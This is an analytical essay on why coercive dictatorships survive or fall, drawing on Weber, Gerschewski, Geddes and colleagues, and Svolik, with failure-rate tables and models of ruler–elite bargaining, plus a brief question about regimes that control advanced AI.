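# Legitimacy and the survival of coercive political regimes

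## Coercion, consent and what it means for a regime to survive

A dictatorship is a government whose leaders did not win power in fair elections, or won it fairly and then shut down the competition. Political scientists have recorded when nearly every dictatorship since the Second World War began and ended, and they use these records to study why some last for generations while others fall within a few years. Scholars have long disagreed about whether dictatorships need their people's consent to survive. Rousseau wrote that the strongest man is never strong enough to be master always, unless he turns his strength into right. Many later scholars have doubted this, and Gerschewski (2013), in *The three pillars of stability*, names Adam Przeworski as the most influential of them. They hold that dictators do not need their people's support, so popular belief in them makes no difference to how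 long they last.

The dispute matters most for coercive regimes, which rely mainly on force or the threat of it to secure obedience. Few would deny that force can subdue a population for a time, but it is less clear how long this can last and whether the people who apply the force must themselves believe in the ruler's right to give orders.

### Regime, leader and spell

How long a dictatorship survives depends on what counts as its end. In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz define a regime as the basic formal and informal rules that determine the group from which leaders can come and who influences policy and the choice of leaders. They include informal rules because many dictators keep a parliament and a constitution for show and make decisions elsewhere. The Somoza family's rule in Nicaragua counts as one regime, even though both the leaders and the electoral rules changed. The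 Sandinistas who followed began another, although there was no democracy in between.

Iran shows how regimes differ from leaders. Reza Shah Pahlavi founded a monarchy there in 1925, and his son succeeded him, governing with a small circle of advisers he chose himself. The revolution of 1979 ended that regime. Clergy and Revolutionary Guard commanders took over decision-making, arrested most of the old elite who had not fled, and made a cleric Supreme Leader. Geddes and colleagues therefore count two regimes since 1925 within a single autocratic spell, an unbroken run of undemocratic years. A third measure, leader tenure, is the time one person holds the top post, and is usually the shortest of the three.

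When they wrote, the Islamic Republic had had two Supreme Leaders, and it now has a third. Israeli and American airstrikes killed Ali Khamenei on 28 February 2026, and the Assembly of Experts, a clerical body, chose his son Mojtaba to replace him a week later, according to Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*. Mojtaba had been a mid-ranking cleric, but Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei* notes that officials presented him as an ayatollah on his appointment, so the rule about where leaders come from held, at least in form. In December the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the system had survived because it rests on "institutions and not individuals", as Israel National News reported in *Iran's Foreign Minister admits he has yet to meet Mojtaba Khamenei* (2026), though a minister has good reason to say this whether or not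 it is true. It is harder to tell who influences policy. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) reports that a group of military, clerical and civilian figures has led decision-making since the killing, and that Mojtaba's own power is unclear. If officers had in fact taken the main decisions away from the clergy, the definition would require counting a new regime from that date, even though the country's name and flag had not changed.

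Such judgements come up often. When one general overthrows another, Geddes and colleagues record only a change of leader if the new leader belongs to the same inner circle. If the coup brings in officers from a different ethnic group, in a country where ethnicity divides politics, they record the end of a regime.

The outcomes of a dictator's fall vary just as much. Assassins killed Egypt's president Anwar Sadat hoping to end his regime, but Hosni Mubarak, a member of the same inner circle, continued it. In Tunisia in 2011, the elites who had backed Zine Ben Ali moved the country towards democracy after he fled. In Iran in 1979, a new dictatorship replaced the old one. Between 1946 and 2010, only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in dictatorships also ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another dictatorship. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes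 therefore led to democracy.

Researchers who use the wrong measure of regime survival can reach badly mistaken conclusions. Geddes and colleagues calculate that treating every change of leader as the end of a regime understates the durability of dictatorships by about 50 per cent, whereas counting only transitions to democracy overstates it by 100 per cent. Przeworski and his co-authors once concluded that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. However, their data covered continuous spells of dictatorship and did not record when one dictator lost power to another because of an economic crisis. They could therefore conclude only that crises do not bring democracy.

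### Four kinds of dictatorship

Geddes and colleagues classify regimes by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces. In a party regime, a ruling party controls them, as the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) did in Mexico until it lost office in 2000. In a monarchy, a royal family controls them, as the Pahlavis did in Iran. In a military regime, the officer corps rules as an institution and other officers can restrain the leader, as in the junta that governed Burma after 1988. In a personalist regime, one person controls all three, unchecked by party or army, as Muammar Qaddafi did in Libya. Some regimes are hybrids, and a few, such as South Africa before 1994, fit none of these classes. South Africa's leaders faced competitive elections, but most of the population had no vote.

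The line between military and personalist rule is the hardest to draw, because a personalist dictator such as Qaddafi can also be an army officer who came to power in a coup. A rival data set classifies any dictator who has ever worn a uniform as military. That rule is simple and easy to replicate, but it puts a strongman whom nobody can contradict in the same class as a general who answers to a council of generals. Geddes and colleagues instead ask their coders more specific questions, such as who controls the security apparatus and whether the dictator has had other officers killed or jailed. The extra work seems worthwhile for studying how regimes fall, because a general's colleagues can remove him without ending the regime.

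### Legitimacy as a belief

*Critical Responsiveness* (2025) opens by asking why people put up with others' power over them and whether they should, and notes that both questions are about legitimacy. Philosophers disagree about the moral question of whether people should. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains, John Rawls tied legitimacy to the justification of coercive power, and Joseph Raz distinguished a state that people merely obey from one that has a right to rule. Why people do put up with power is a factual question, and social scientists mostly follow Max Weber in answering it.

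*The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (Weber, 1922) defines power as the probability of getting one's way despite resistance, on whatever basis. It defines rule, or *Herrschaft*, more narrowly, as the probability that a given group of people will obey a given command. They may obey out of habit, affection, material interest or attachment to an ideal. Weber thought that these motives, even combined, were too unreliable to sustain a system of rule, and that every such system also tries to cultivate a belief in its legitimacy. He describes this claim as an induction from experience but counts no cases, so it is better read as a hypothesis than as a finding. The belief can rest on law, when people accept that the ruler holds office under valid rules; on tradition; or on charisma, meaning devotion to a person whom followers regard as exceptional.

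Legitimacy in this sense implies no approval, because it depends on whether enough people think a government has the right to rule, not on whether the government is cruel or just. Dictatorships can therefore be legitimate, as El-Menshawy points out in *Why autocrats’ strategies of legitimation are worth studying*, though it may be very difficult to find out whether a particular one is, because people who live under surveillance censor their answers to surveys. Political scientists call it preference falsification when people publicly profess support that they do not privately feel. Obedience is also poor evidence that people believe in a government's right to rule. Weber had already noted that whole groups may feign loyalty out of opportunism, and that others submit because they are helpless and have no acceptable alternative.

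The political theorist David Beetham objected that Weber's concept of legitimacy leaves out people's ideas of what would justify a government. For Beetham, a power relationship is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of the beliefs of those involved, rather than because they believe it is legitimate. So if people think prosperity entitles a government to rule, an outsider can tell without a survey that a government that has promised prosperity is in trouble when the economy fails.

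For coercive regimes, the most important passage in Weber concerns the ruler's staff, the officials, guards and soldiers who carry out commands. Weber says that if the ruler and the staff share an interest against the subjects, and the subjects are helpless, the ruler can drop even the pretence of legitimacy towards them. One of his examples is the Praetorians, the bodyguard of the Roman emperors. But the relation between ruler and staff still needs some basis, and Weber considered purely material interest a relatively unstable one. The likely reason is that a ruler who uses guards to frighten his subjects needs other guards to frighten the first ones, and sooner or later he has to rely on people who obey for some reason other than fear. The Praetorians murdered several of the emperors they protected. If this is right, a government that most of its people detest may be quite secure so long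 as its enforcers think it entitled to command them. Popular indifference will not save a government once its enforcers stop believing this.

### Three dangers and three supports

Belief in a dictatorship's legitimacy is only one of the things that might keep it in power. Gerschewski (2013) considers this belief alongside two other factors and matches each with the threat it is meant to contain.

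| Source of danger | Support | Motive for compliance | Typical means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary citizens, who may rise up | Legitimation | A sense that the regime is right, or at least acquiescence | Economic growth, public order, ideology, religion, nationalism |
| Organised opposition | Repression | Fear | Surveillance, denial of jobs, arrests, violence against crowds |
| The ruling elite, which may split | Co-optation | Calculation of advantage | Offices, seats in a party or parliament, patronage |

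Legitimation is whatever rulers do to create belief in their right to rule. Gerschewski follows the political scientist David Easton in dividing the support it wins into two kinds. People give specific support in return for benefits such as rising incomes or safe streets. They give diffuse support to what the regime is or represents, such as a religion, a nation or a revolution. East Germany's rulers relied at first on a utopian promise, but from the 1970s they came under pressure to show results and could not. Legitimation in Gerschewski's sense may aim at anything from active consent to mere toleration. This breadth makes the concept easy to apply but hard to test, because toleration and fear look much the same from outside.

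Repression is the use or threat of force against actual or possible opponents. High-intensity repression is visible and targets well-known leaders, large organisations or crowds, while low-intensity repression works through informers, harassment and blocked careers. Gerschewski argues that no regime can survive on repression alone in the long run because it costs too much, and cites the saying attributed to Talleyrand that one can do anything with bayonets except sit on them. But he doesn't estimate the cost, and his argument depends on the assumption that force stays expensive.

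Gerschewski uses "co-optation" to mean tying influential people, above all generals and business leaders, to the regime. He counts benefits for the wider public as a source of specific support instead. The regime has to give each of these influential people enough to stay loyal without letting any grow too strong. The Burmese junta reserved separate fields of activity for its officers to profit from, and collected incriminating evidence against them in case it had to discipline one.

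None of these supports exists when a regime begins, and Gerschewski describes three ways in which they grow. Most commonly, rulers keep adding money and power from outside, and the process stops when those resources run out. More rarely, a support sustains its own growth because each addition is worth more than the last. A new police post, for instance, is more useful when it can exchange reports with a hundred others, and Gerschewski thinks that North Korea's network of camps and security agencies grew in this way in the late 1950s. Finally, the supports can strengthen one another. Co-optation wins over ambitious people who might have led an opposition, while repression makes it harder for those who remain to gather followers. Elites are also easier to win over when people believe in the regime.

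Gerschewski sees the link between legitimation and repression as the weak one. Popular support leaves fewer opponents to repress, but repression can destroy that support, which calls for more repression and can start a downward spiral. Studies of how repression affects protest conflict, with some finding that it increases protest, others that it reduces it, and others that it has no effect. Much may depend on how the regime justifies its rule. A ruler with a strong ideology can present harsh repression as a defence of the cause, whereas one who promises comfort and order has more difficulty justifying army violence against citizens. Gerschewski therefore expects stable dictatorships to cluster in two forms, one that combines ideology, a party and harsh repression, and another that combines economic performance, patronage and softer repression while keeping citizens out of politics.

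Gerschewski's 2013 article illustrates these ideas with cases but, as he says himself, does not test them. His later book, *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, tests the two forms against 45 East Asian regimes. It also puts more weight on trade-offs. Money spent on the police is not available for the generals, and favours to one group offend another. Gerschewski grants in the book that democracies must also deal with a public, an opposition and an elite, so the scheme alone does not distinguish coercive regimes from others.

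### What the regime types leave out

Most statistics on survival compare party, military and personalist regimes and monarchies, often by their failure rate, the probability that a regime in power at the start of a year ends within that year. These types classify regimes by who rules, so a party regime, though it has members and a doctrine, does not necessarily depend more on consent than the others do. Geddes and colleagues say that the types capture something different from repressiveness, and scores on the widely used Polity scale, which rates how democratic a government's institutions are, vary a great deal within each type. East Germany, which walled its citizens in, and Mexico, where the PRI won many real votes in years of growth, were both party regimes. If party regimes outlast the others, the cause may be that people believe in them, that a party is a good way to share offices among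 rivals, or that it helps the police learn who is discontented. Comparing types is therefore only an indirect test of how much consent helps a regime survive.

A government, company or international authority that controlled advanced AI for generations would also have to deal with the public, organised opponents and its own staff. If machines did much of the work that soldiers, police and officials do now, how much would it need people to believe in its right to rule, and which people?

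## How long different kinds of dictatorship last

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, lists the 280 dictatorships that held power at some time between 1946 and 2010 in independent countries with more than a million people. The list covers 4,587 country-years of dictatorship. Fifty-four of the regimes were still in power in 2010, and the other 226 had ended. That is a failure rate of 226 in 4,587, or 4.9 per cent, so about one dictatorship in twenty ended in an average year. The rate differs greatly between kinds of regime, and it depends on many decisions about what counts as a regime's beginning and end.

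### When a regime begins and ends

Geddes and colleagues usually date a dictatorship from the day someone takes executive power by any means other than a reasonably fair, competitive election in which at least a tenth of the population could vote. If an elected government turns into a dictatorship, they date the regime from the day the government limits later competition, for example by arresting opposition politicians. They also count a country as a dictatorship if its army allows elections but either bans a party that many people would vote for or dictates policy in important areas.

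A regime ends when an opponent of the incumbents wins a competitive election and the rulers let the winner take office. It also ends when a coup, uprising, rebellion or invasion brings to power a group that follows different rules, or when the rulers change who may lead or make policy. Years of foreign occupation, of anarchy, and of provisional government during a transition to democracy fall into separate categories and do not count toward the duration of any dictatorship.

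Bolivia shows how much these rules matter. Serving or retired military men governed the country from 1964 to 1979, but Geddes and colleagues count three regimes in that period rather than one lasting fifteen years. General René Barrientos ruled with a populist faction of the army and civilian allies until he died in 1969. General Alfredo Ovando then put a junta of senior officers in charge, and in 1971 Colonel Hugo Banzer replaced it with a regime he controlled personally.

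Estimates of how long dictatorships last depend on what is measured. The median regime in this list lasted 14 years, while dictators themselves lasted about seven years on average before someone removed them. Many researchers instead measure the time until a country becomes democratic. The median is 28 years if they count until a country scores 7 on the Polity scale, and 23 years in the data set of José Antonio Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Raymond Vreeland, the main rival to that of Geddes and colleagues. Both figures describe autocratic spells, which often contain several regimes.

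The error from measuring spells instead of regimes depends on the kind of regime. Party regimes and monarchies lasted about as long as the typical spell, so the error is small for them. Military and personalist regimes, the most fragile dictatorships, had a median life of only eight years, and measuring them by spells would make them look nearly three times as durable as they were.

### Failure rates by type

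In the data of Geddes and colleagues, about 13 per cent of military regimes failed each year, compared with about 2 per cent of monarchies. Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) report in *Military Rule* that military regimes do not last as long as democracies or any other kind of dictatorship. This is surprising because officers control the weapons and command a disciplined hierarchy, so their regimes should last longest if the means of coercion were enough to keep a government in power.

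*What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (Geddes 1999) provides useful figures for party and personalist regimes from an earlier and smaller data set. It compares regimes that had fallen with those still in power in 1998. It excludes monarchies, regimes that foreign armies kept in place, and regimes that lasted less than three years.

| Type | Regimes that had ended | Their average life | Regimes still in power in 1998 | Their average age | Average share failing in each five-year period |
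|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 31 | 8.8 years | 4 | 7.3 years | 35% |
| Personalist | 43 | 15.1 years | 8 | 18.8 years | 20% |
| Party | 17 | 22.7 years | 17 | 35.1 years | 8% |

The average lifespans in this table, which scholars often quote, understate the advantage of party regimes, because half of the party regimes were still in power and were already much older on average than the ones that had fallen. A better measure divides the number of failures by all the years in which a regime of that type could have failed, including the survivors' years. It excludes each regime's first three years, because a regime that fell that early would not be on the list. This gives failure rates of about 2 per cent a year for party regimes, 7 per cent for personalist regimes and 16 per cent for military regimes. These rates are probably a little low, because some regimes were already old in 1946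 and the count includes their earlier years, when a failure would not have been listed either.

The military rate of 16 per cent differs from the later 13 per cent partly because the later figure also covers hybrids of military and personalist rule, and countries where the army controls politics from behind an elected government. The three-year rule also matters, because most of the short-lived regimes that Geddes left out were military. The political scientist Eric Nordlinger, who included them, found that military regimes lasted only five years on average.

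Six of the party regimes that Geddes counted as still in power, including Mexico's and Taiwan's, had already won elections that outside observers judged free and fair. She counted them as surviving because nobody could yet know whether they would leave office if they lost. Under her looser criteria, which treat such elections as the end of a dictatorship, the failure rate of party regimes rises from about 1.9 to 2.6 per cent a year.

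### The odds of lasting a century

Small differences in annual failure rates lead to very large differences in survival over generations. If a regime has the same probability *h* of failing each year, its chance of surviving for *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. A military regime with an annual failure rate of 13 per cent has an 87 per cent chance of surviving one year, a 76 per cent chance of surviving two, and an even chance of surviving about five. The same formula gives the other figures below.

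| Annual failure rate | Kind of regime | Even chance of lasting | Chance of 20 years | Chance of 50 years | Chance of 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | Military | 5 years | 6% | 0.1% | about 1 in a million |
| 7% | Personalist (1999 data) | 10 years | 23% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 4.9% | All 280 dictatorships | 14 years | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 2% | Monarchy; party (1999 data) | 34 years | 67% | 36% | 13% |
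| 0.7% | Rate needed for an even chance of a century | 99 years | 87% | 70% | 50% |

To have an even chance of lasting a century, a regime would need a failure rate of about 0.7 per cent a year, roughly a third of the rate for monarchies. For a 90 per cent chance, it would need about 0.1 per cent. No type of dictatorship in the post-war record comes close to that rate.

The estimates for the most durable types rest on few cases. In the list of Geddes and colleagues, 12 monarchies fell and seven were still in power when they wrote. With so few failures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the annual rate of failure runs from about 1 to 3.5 per cent, which puts the chance of lasting a century between 37 and 3 per cent. The coding of party regimes matters almost as much, because a different coding raises their annual rate of failure from 1.9 to 2.6 per cent and cuts their chance of lasting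 a century from about 14 per cent to 7 per cent. The list also covers only 65 years, so any statement about a century assumes that later decades resemble the ones on record.

### Whether regimes become safer with age

The table assumes that a regime is as likely to fall in its fiftieth year as in its first. There are good reasons to doubt this, but some suggest that the risk rises with age and others that it falls.

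New regimes are often disorganised. Geddes and colleagues describe military governments just after a coup as somewhat chaotic, with junta members coming and going and nobody sure how decisions will be made. A regime that gets through this period has settled some of the quarrels that might have destroyed it. But personalist regimes depend on one man's life. Of the 51 that Geddes studied, only four survived for more than a short time after the dictator's death or removal, so the danger must rise as he ages. Hanne Fjelde, whose work Geddes and colleagues review, found that civil war also becomes more likely the longer the military stays in power.

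Even if old regimes fail less often than young ones, this would not prove that age had made any of them safer. Suppose that a hundred regimes start on the same day, half with a 13 per cent chance of failing each year and half with a 2 per cent chance, and that these chances never change. In the first year 7.5 per cent of the regimes fail. After twenty years only about three of the fragile regimes remain, but 33 of the sturdy ones do, so the failure rate of the whole group has dropped to 2.9 per cent although no regime has become safer. Old age would still be good evidence that a regime was one of the sturdy ones, but the founders of a new regime could not count on becoming safer merely by holding on.

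The post-war totals are consistent with a constant failure rate. A rate of 4.9 per cent a year would give a median lifespan of just under 14 years, and Geddes and colleagues report a median of 14. This is only weak evidence, however, because some of the regimes were already old when the record began and others were still in power when it ended.

There is better evidence that the risk changes from one period to another. In Geddes's figures, only 4 per cent of party regimes fell in the late 1980s, but 26 per cent fell between 1990 and 1994, as Soviet power collapsed. Geddes, Wright and Frantz count 16 communist countries in 1988. Within a few years five of them had ceased to exist, one had fallen to warlords and five had become democracies. If each regime had faced a separate risk of 2 per cent a year, one or two of the 16 would have fallen in five years, not eleven. Many of these regimes were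 about forty years old, and their age did not protect them. The survival formula treats every year as an independent draw, but regimes that share a patron or an ideology can all be in danger at once.

The same pattern appears in a longer record. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes, democratic and undemocratic, from 1789 to 2016. Between 1880 and the First World War, 1 to 5 per cent of the world's regimes broke down each year. About 20 per cent broke down in the revolutionary year of 1848, and almost as many did in the years directly after each world war. Breakdowns have been relatively rare since 1995, so a forecast based only on the quiet years would be too optimistic about survival. A forecast based on 1946 to 2010 would include the coups of the 1960s and 1970s and the fall of communism, which may or may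 not have equivalents in future.

Djuve and colleagues also set a lower threshold for what counts as a new regime. For the years and countries that the two data sets share, they count 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 280 dictatorships and 207 periods of democracy. They divide the Shah's Iran, for example, at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953, because they think an elected prime minister had real power before that coup and the Shah ruled personally after it. With nearly twice as many regimes in the same number of years, the average regime lasts about half as long. A claim that a regime would survive for a century therefore means little unless it specifies how much the regime could change and still count as the same one.

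### Whether the type of regime causes the difference

There are several reasons to be cautious about concluding that the type of regime causes the differences in failure rates. Unless it does, those rates are not evidence that a ruler would last longer by building a party and keeping the generals out of government.

Scholars disagree about which regimes belong to which type. Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland count 1,737 country-years of military rule between 1946 and 2008, whereas Geddes and colleagues count 575. The difference comes mostly from strongmen such as Idi Amin in Uganda, an officer who had many other officers murdered and answered to none of them. Egypt is another disputed case. Officers or former officers led it from 1952 until 2011, which amounts to nearly sixty years of military government if regimes are classified by the leader's military background. Geddes and colleagues treat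 Egypt as a hybrid and group it with the party regimes, because its ruling party had some influence over decisions. Classifications like this make party regimes look more durable and military regimes less durable.

A researcher who knows that a regime lasted sixty years may be more inclined to believe that it had a strong party. The uniform rule that Cheibub and his co-authors use protects against this bias, and Geddes and colleagues try to limit it by asking their coders for facts. But the failure rate that Geddes and colleagues report for military regimes applies to rule by a group of officers, so it doesn't show that officers in general hold power only briefly.

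Timing can also distort the comparison. Geddes and colleagues explain in their study of military rule that strongmen usually emerge after a coup, as one officer gradually pushes the others aside. A junta that falls in its second year counts as a military regime, while one that survives may become personalist and leave the military category. Some of the apparent fragility of military regimes could therefore come from reclassifying the successful ones. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect.

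Personal power is a matter of degree. Geddes and colleagues place regimes on a continuum from party to personalist rule, with a cutoff between the two. They note that Egypt and Tunisia were both close to the cutoff because their dictators had taken many decisions into their own hands. In their later book, *How Dictatorships Work*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) report that when a leader concentrates power, regimes led by soldiers last longer but regimes led by parties end sooner. This is hard to reconcile with a simple ranking of regime types. It suggests that one-man rule makes a quarrelling junta more durable but damages a party that was already working well.

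The case for parties has a similar weakness. About 60 per cent of dictators who seized power by force later created a party or allied themselves with an existing one. Geddes and colleagues cite a finding that regimes founded by military leaders who later created a party lasted, on average, three times as long as military-founded regimes without a civilian party. But a dictator who falls after six months has had no time to found a party, and one who expects to fall soon has little reason to try. This must explain some of the threefold difference. A fair comparison would measure survival from the day the party was founded and compare each regime with others that had already lasted as long without one.

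The political scientist Benjamin Smith extended the objection in *Life of the Party* (2005), arguing that strong ruling parties come from difficult beginnings. Rulers who faced well-organised opponents and had no easy income from oil or foreign aid had to make real concessions to a broad range of groups and build an organisation to hold them together. Rulers with weak opponents and plenty of money could do without this, so they never developed strong parties, and the ones they had collapsed in the first serious crisis. If Smith is right, the conditions of a regime's founding explain both its strong party and its long life, and a dictator who sets up a party in comfortable times should not expect the same protection.

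Smith's argument allows that parties may matter, since the organisations that rulers built under pressure may have later kept them in power. But it does mean that the failure rates are safer to use for prediction than for advice. Someone who knows only that a regime has a long-established ruling party can reasonably expect it to outlast a junta, but these comparisons don't show how much longer the junta would last if it founded a party.

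### How democracies compare

Democracies outlast military regimes, as they should if consent makes governments durable, but whether they outlast other kinds of dictatorship depends heavily on how rich the country is. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi, whose work Geddes reviews, found that democracies survive in countries above a certain level of economic development. Below that level, the poorer the country, the more likely it is to return to dictatorship.

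Dictatorship does not seem to make up for this with faster growth. *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996) reports that studies had found no clear effect of regime type on economic growth, and that poor democracies invested slightly more than poor dictatorships.

Djuve and colleagues compare regimes by degree of democracy. They find that full democracies and full dictatorships both break down less often than regimes in between, such as those that hold elections but restrict the competition. These mixed regimes are especially prone to coups and to incumbents changing the rules themselves. The pattern is clearest between the First World War and the years just after the Cold War, and weaker in other periods. One explanation is that a mixed regime represses too little to deter its opponents and shares too little power to satisfy them. If so, a secure dictatorship that begins to seek consent through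 limited elections may be more likely to break down until it becomes more democratic.

Democracies have the advantage of routinely replacing their leaders without changing the regime. Some dictatorships can do this too. Geddes and colleagues give the example of China, which has had one regime since 1949 under a series of leaders from Mao Zedong to Xi Jinping.

Djuve and colleagues find that dictatorships, like other regimes, are less likely to break down where incomes are higher, perhaps because people have fewer grievances and rulers have more money for police and patronage. They cite Ryan Kennedy's explanation for why earlier studies had found no link between income and the move to democracy. He argues that rich dictatorships are less likely to fall than poor ones, but that democracy is much more likely to follow when they do.

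## How rulers and elites hold together or split

Most dictators who lose power against their will lose it to people who worked for them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik (2012) counted 316 leaders of dictatorships who left office between 1946 and 2008 by means other than a natural death or a regular procedure, such as an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession. He could clearly establish how 303 of them left.

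| How the dictator lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers carried it out. The term covers both the overthrow of Kwame Nkrumah by officers in Ghana in 1966 and Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Insiders remain by far the most common cause of removal when Svolik leaves out dictators who lasted less than a year, so the result doesn't depend on weak newcomers.

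The figure of two thirds for removals by insiders leaves out rulers who died in office or handed over power by the rules. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that about two thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships broke official rules or established conventions, so insiders removed somewhat under half of all the dictators who left office. The count also covers leaders rather than regimes, and some leaders fell for more than one reason. Nicolae Ceauşescu of Romania is counted as the victim of an uprising, but he fell only after the army refused to go on using force against the crowds. Conversely, some of the 205 coups probably happened because generals feared an uprising. Even so, a dictator is clearly far from safe when the population is quiet.

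### The bargain between a ruler and his allies

Svolik notes that few dictators control enough soldiers, money and officials to govern alone. Bashar al-Assad, who had trained as an eye doctor before becoming president of Syria in 2000, depended on a coalition of army veterans, businessmen and Baath Party officials that his father had put together. A dictator promises such people a share of offices, income and decisions in return for their support. No independent authority can enforce this bargain, as courts can enforce power-sharing rules in a democracy, and everyone involved knows that a quarrel may end in violence.

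This gives the ruler a reason to cheat his allies. He might put a loyal cousin in charge of the police or keep back some of the oil money, and each step gives him more power at their expense. The allies can punish him only by trying to overthrow him, and since they may die if they fail, they are unlikely to try over one appointment. They also cannot be sure whether the ruler has taken the oil money or the price has fallen, and none of them can safely ask the others whether they would join a revolt. The ruler therefore does best to take power gradually, without drawing attention.

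The model in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) helps to explain why each success makes the next one easier. If a government needs the backing of people who hold 60 per cent of all power (troops, money and followers combined) and the ruler personally holds 20 per cent, he needs allies with another 40. Outsiders hold the remaining 40. A challenger who has won over all the outsiders still needs 20 points more, so half of the ruler's allies, measured by power, must desert him. In general, if a government needs a share *κ* of all power and the ruler holds *λ*, the fraction of his allies who must desert is (2*κ* − 1)/(*κ* − *λ*). The table applies this formula to a ruler who gradually increases his share.

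| Ruler's own share of power | Share he needs from allies | Fraction of allies who must desert to remove him |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 40% |
| 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 67% |
| 35% | 25% | 80% |
| 40% | 20% | 100% |

Above 40 per cent, nobody can form a government without him.

The same fraction affects each ally's decision. An ally hears of a challenger's offer privately and imprecisely, and must guess what the others will do. Boix and Svolik show that an ally who is exactly undecided should regard every level of support for the revolt as equally likely. If 80 per cent of the allies must desert for the revolt to succeed, the undecided ally gives it an 80 per cent chance of failing. Let *ρ* be the fraction who must desert, *b* the ally's present reward and *r* the punishment for joining a failed revolt. Loyalty earns *b* only if the revolt fails, so it is worth *ρb* on average.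 Joining is worth the challenger's offer minus the expected punishment, *ρr*. The ally should therefore join only if the offer exceeds *ρ*(*b* + *r*).

With a reward and a punishment of 10 units each, the challenger has to offer 10 units when the ruler holds 20 per cent of all power, and 16 when he holds 35 per cent. The ruler's extra power raises the required offer by 60 per cent without his paying his allies more. He could raise it as much by paying them more or by punishing traitors more harshly, so in this model co-optation and repression can replace each other.

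In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009), Svolik distinguishes contested dictatorships, in which the ruler's allies can still threaten him, from established ones, in which they no longer can. Stalin became an established dictator during the purges of the late 1930s, and Mao Zedong did so around 1958. Svolik expects few dictators to become established, because they must succeed at several power grabs in a row. A ruler who needed five and had a 70 per cent chance of succeeding at each would complete all five only 17 per cent of the time.

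Established rulers tend to stay in power for a long time and to lose it in ways other than being overthrown by their inner circle. A foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. These examples fit the theory, but the reasoning is circular if a ruler counts as established only because his inner circle never overthrew him. A fair test needs separate evidence of his power, such as his ability to jail or kill senior colleagues, from before anyone knew how his rule would end.

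### What councils and parties add

More than half of all dictatorships since 1950 have had a legislature or at least one party, and many of the rest have had a ruling council. Boix and Svolik think these bodies help rulers and allies trust each other by supplying information. Suppose a state has money to share in six years out of ten, the ruler has promised his allies part of it, and a revolt would succeed half the time. The allies cannot inspect the accounts, so to keep the ruler honest they have to threaten revolt whenever they receive nothing, including in the four years out of ten when there is nothing to share. Even a ruler who never cheats then has a 20 per cent chance of losing power in any year.

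Such a ruler has less reason to be honest. In the model, he keeps the bargain only if he values a benefit next year at 80 per cent or more of the same benefit now. If a council shows the allies the true accounts, they can spare him in the bad years. An honest ruler can then expect to keep his job, so the threshold falls to 69 per cent.

Regular procedure also makes cheating easier to notice. If a politburo meets on fixed days and must approve every appointment, all its members notice at once when a meeting is skipped or a general is appointed without their approval. Each member knows that the others have noticed, which makes it less dangerous to raise the matter.

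But a council is useful only while its members could still overthrow the ruler. The Soviet Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, is a good example because its formal rules barely changed while the balance of power around it did. Until the purges, its members debated and decided the main questions together. Afterwards Stalin met a handful of favourites late at night, kept no records, and decided himself who belonged. The Second World War forced him to give his associates more independence, but he attacked them personally once it was over. When his health failed and he was often away from Moscow, the others began meeting regularly again, 39 times in 1950, 38 in 1951 and 42 in 1952, with set agendas and committees. Their procedures became the basis for collective leadership after his death. In 1957 several members suspected that Khrushchev planned to get rid of them and tried to remove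 him first, but failed.

Mexico had more than fifty presidents in the four decades after independence, and generals were still fighting over the presidency in the 1920s. After an assassin killed Álvaro Obregón, who was the strongest of these generals, Plutarco Elías Calles barred the top generals from running for president. In 1929 he brought the country's political bosses into a single party, the forerunner of the PRI. About a quarter of the army revolted against these changes and lost, and there were no insurrections after that. By 1934 the party's rules decided who got which office. Boix and Svolik credit the party with the peace that followed. But the government also defeated its armed rivals in the year the party began, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the peace.

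A party can also make a ruler's promises believable. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that this works if the party really controls access to political posts and its members expect it to last. An ambitious official may then be willing to wait ten years for a ministry. If the ruler hands out ministries on a whim, the official has little reason to wait and may prefer to join a plot. The problem of making promises believable starts before the ruler takes office. Myerson (2008), in *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, focuses on how supporters can trust a new leader who needs them to take risks for him now but will decide on their rewards later, when he may need them less.

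An army can itself pose the threat that leads a dictator to share power. In *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals*, Geddes (2009) argues that commanders of a professional army can credibly promise to support a dictator who shares power with the officer corps and threaten to oust one who does not. A dictator who faces such an army does best to accept institutions that require him to consult it.

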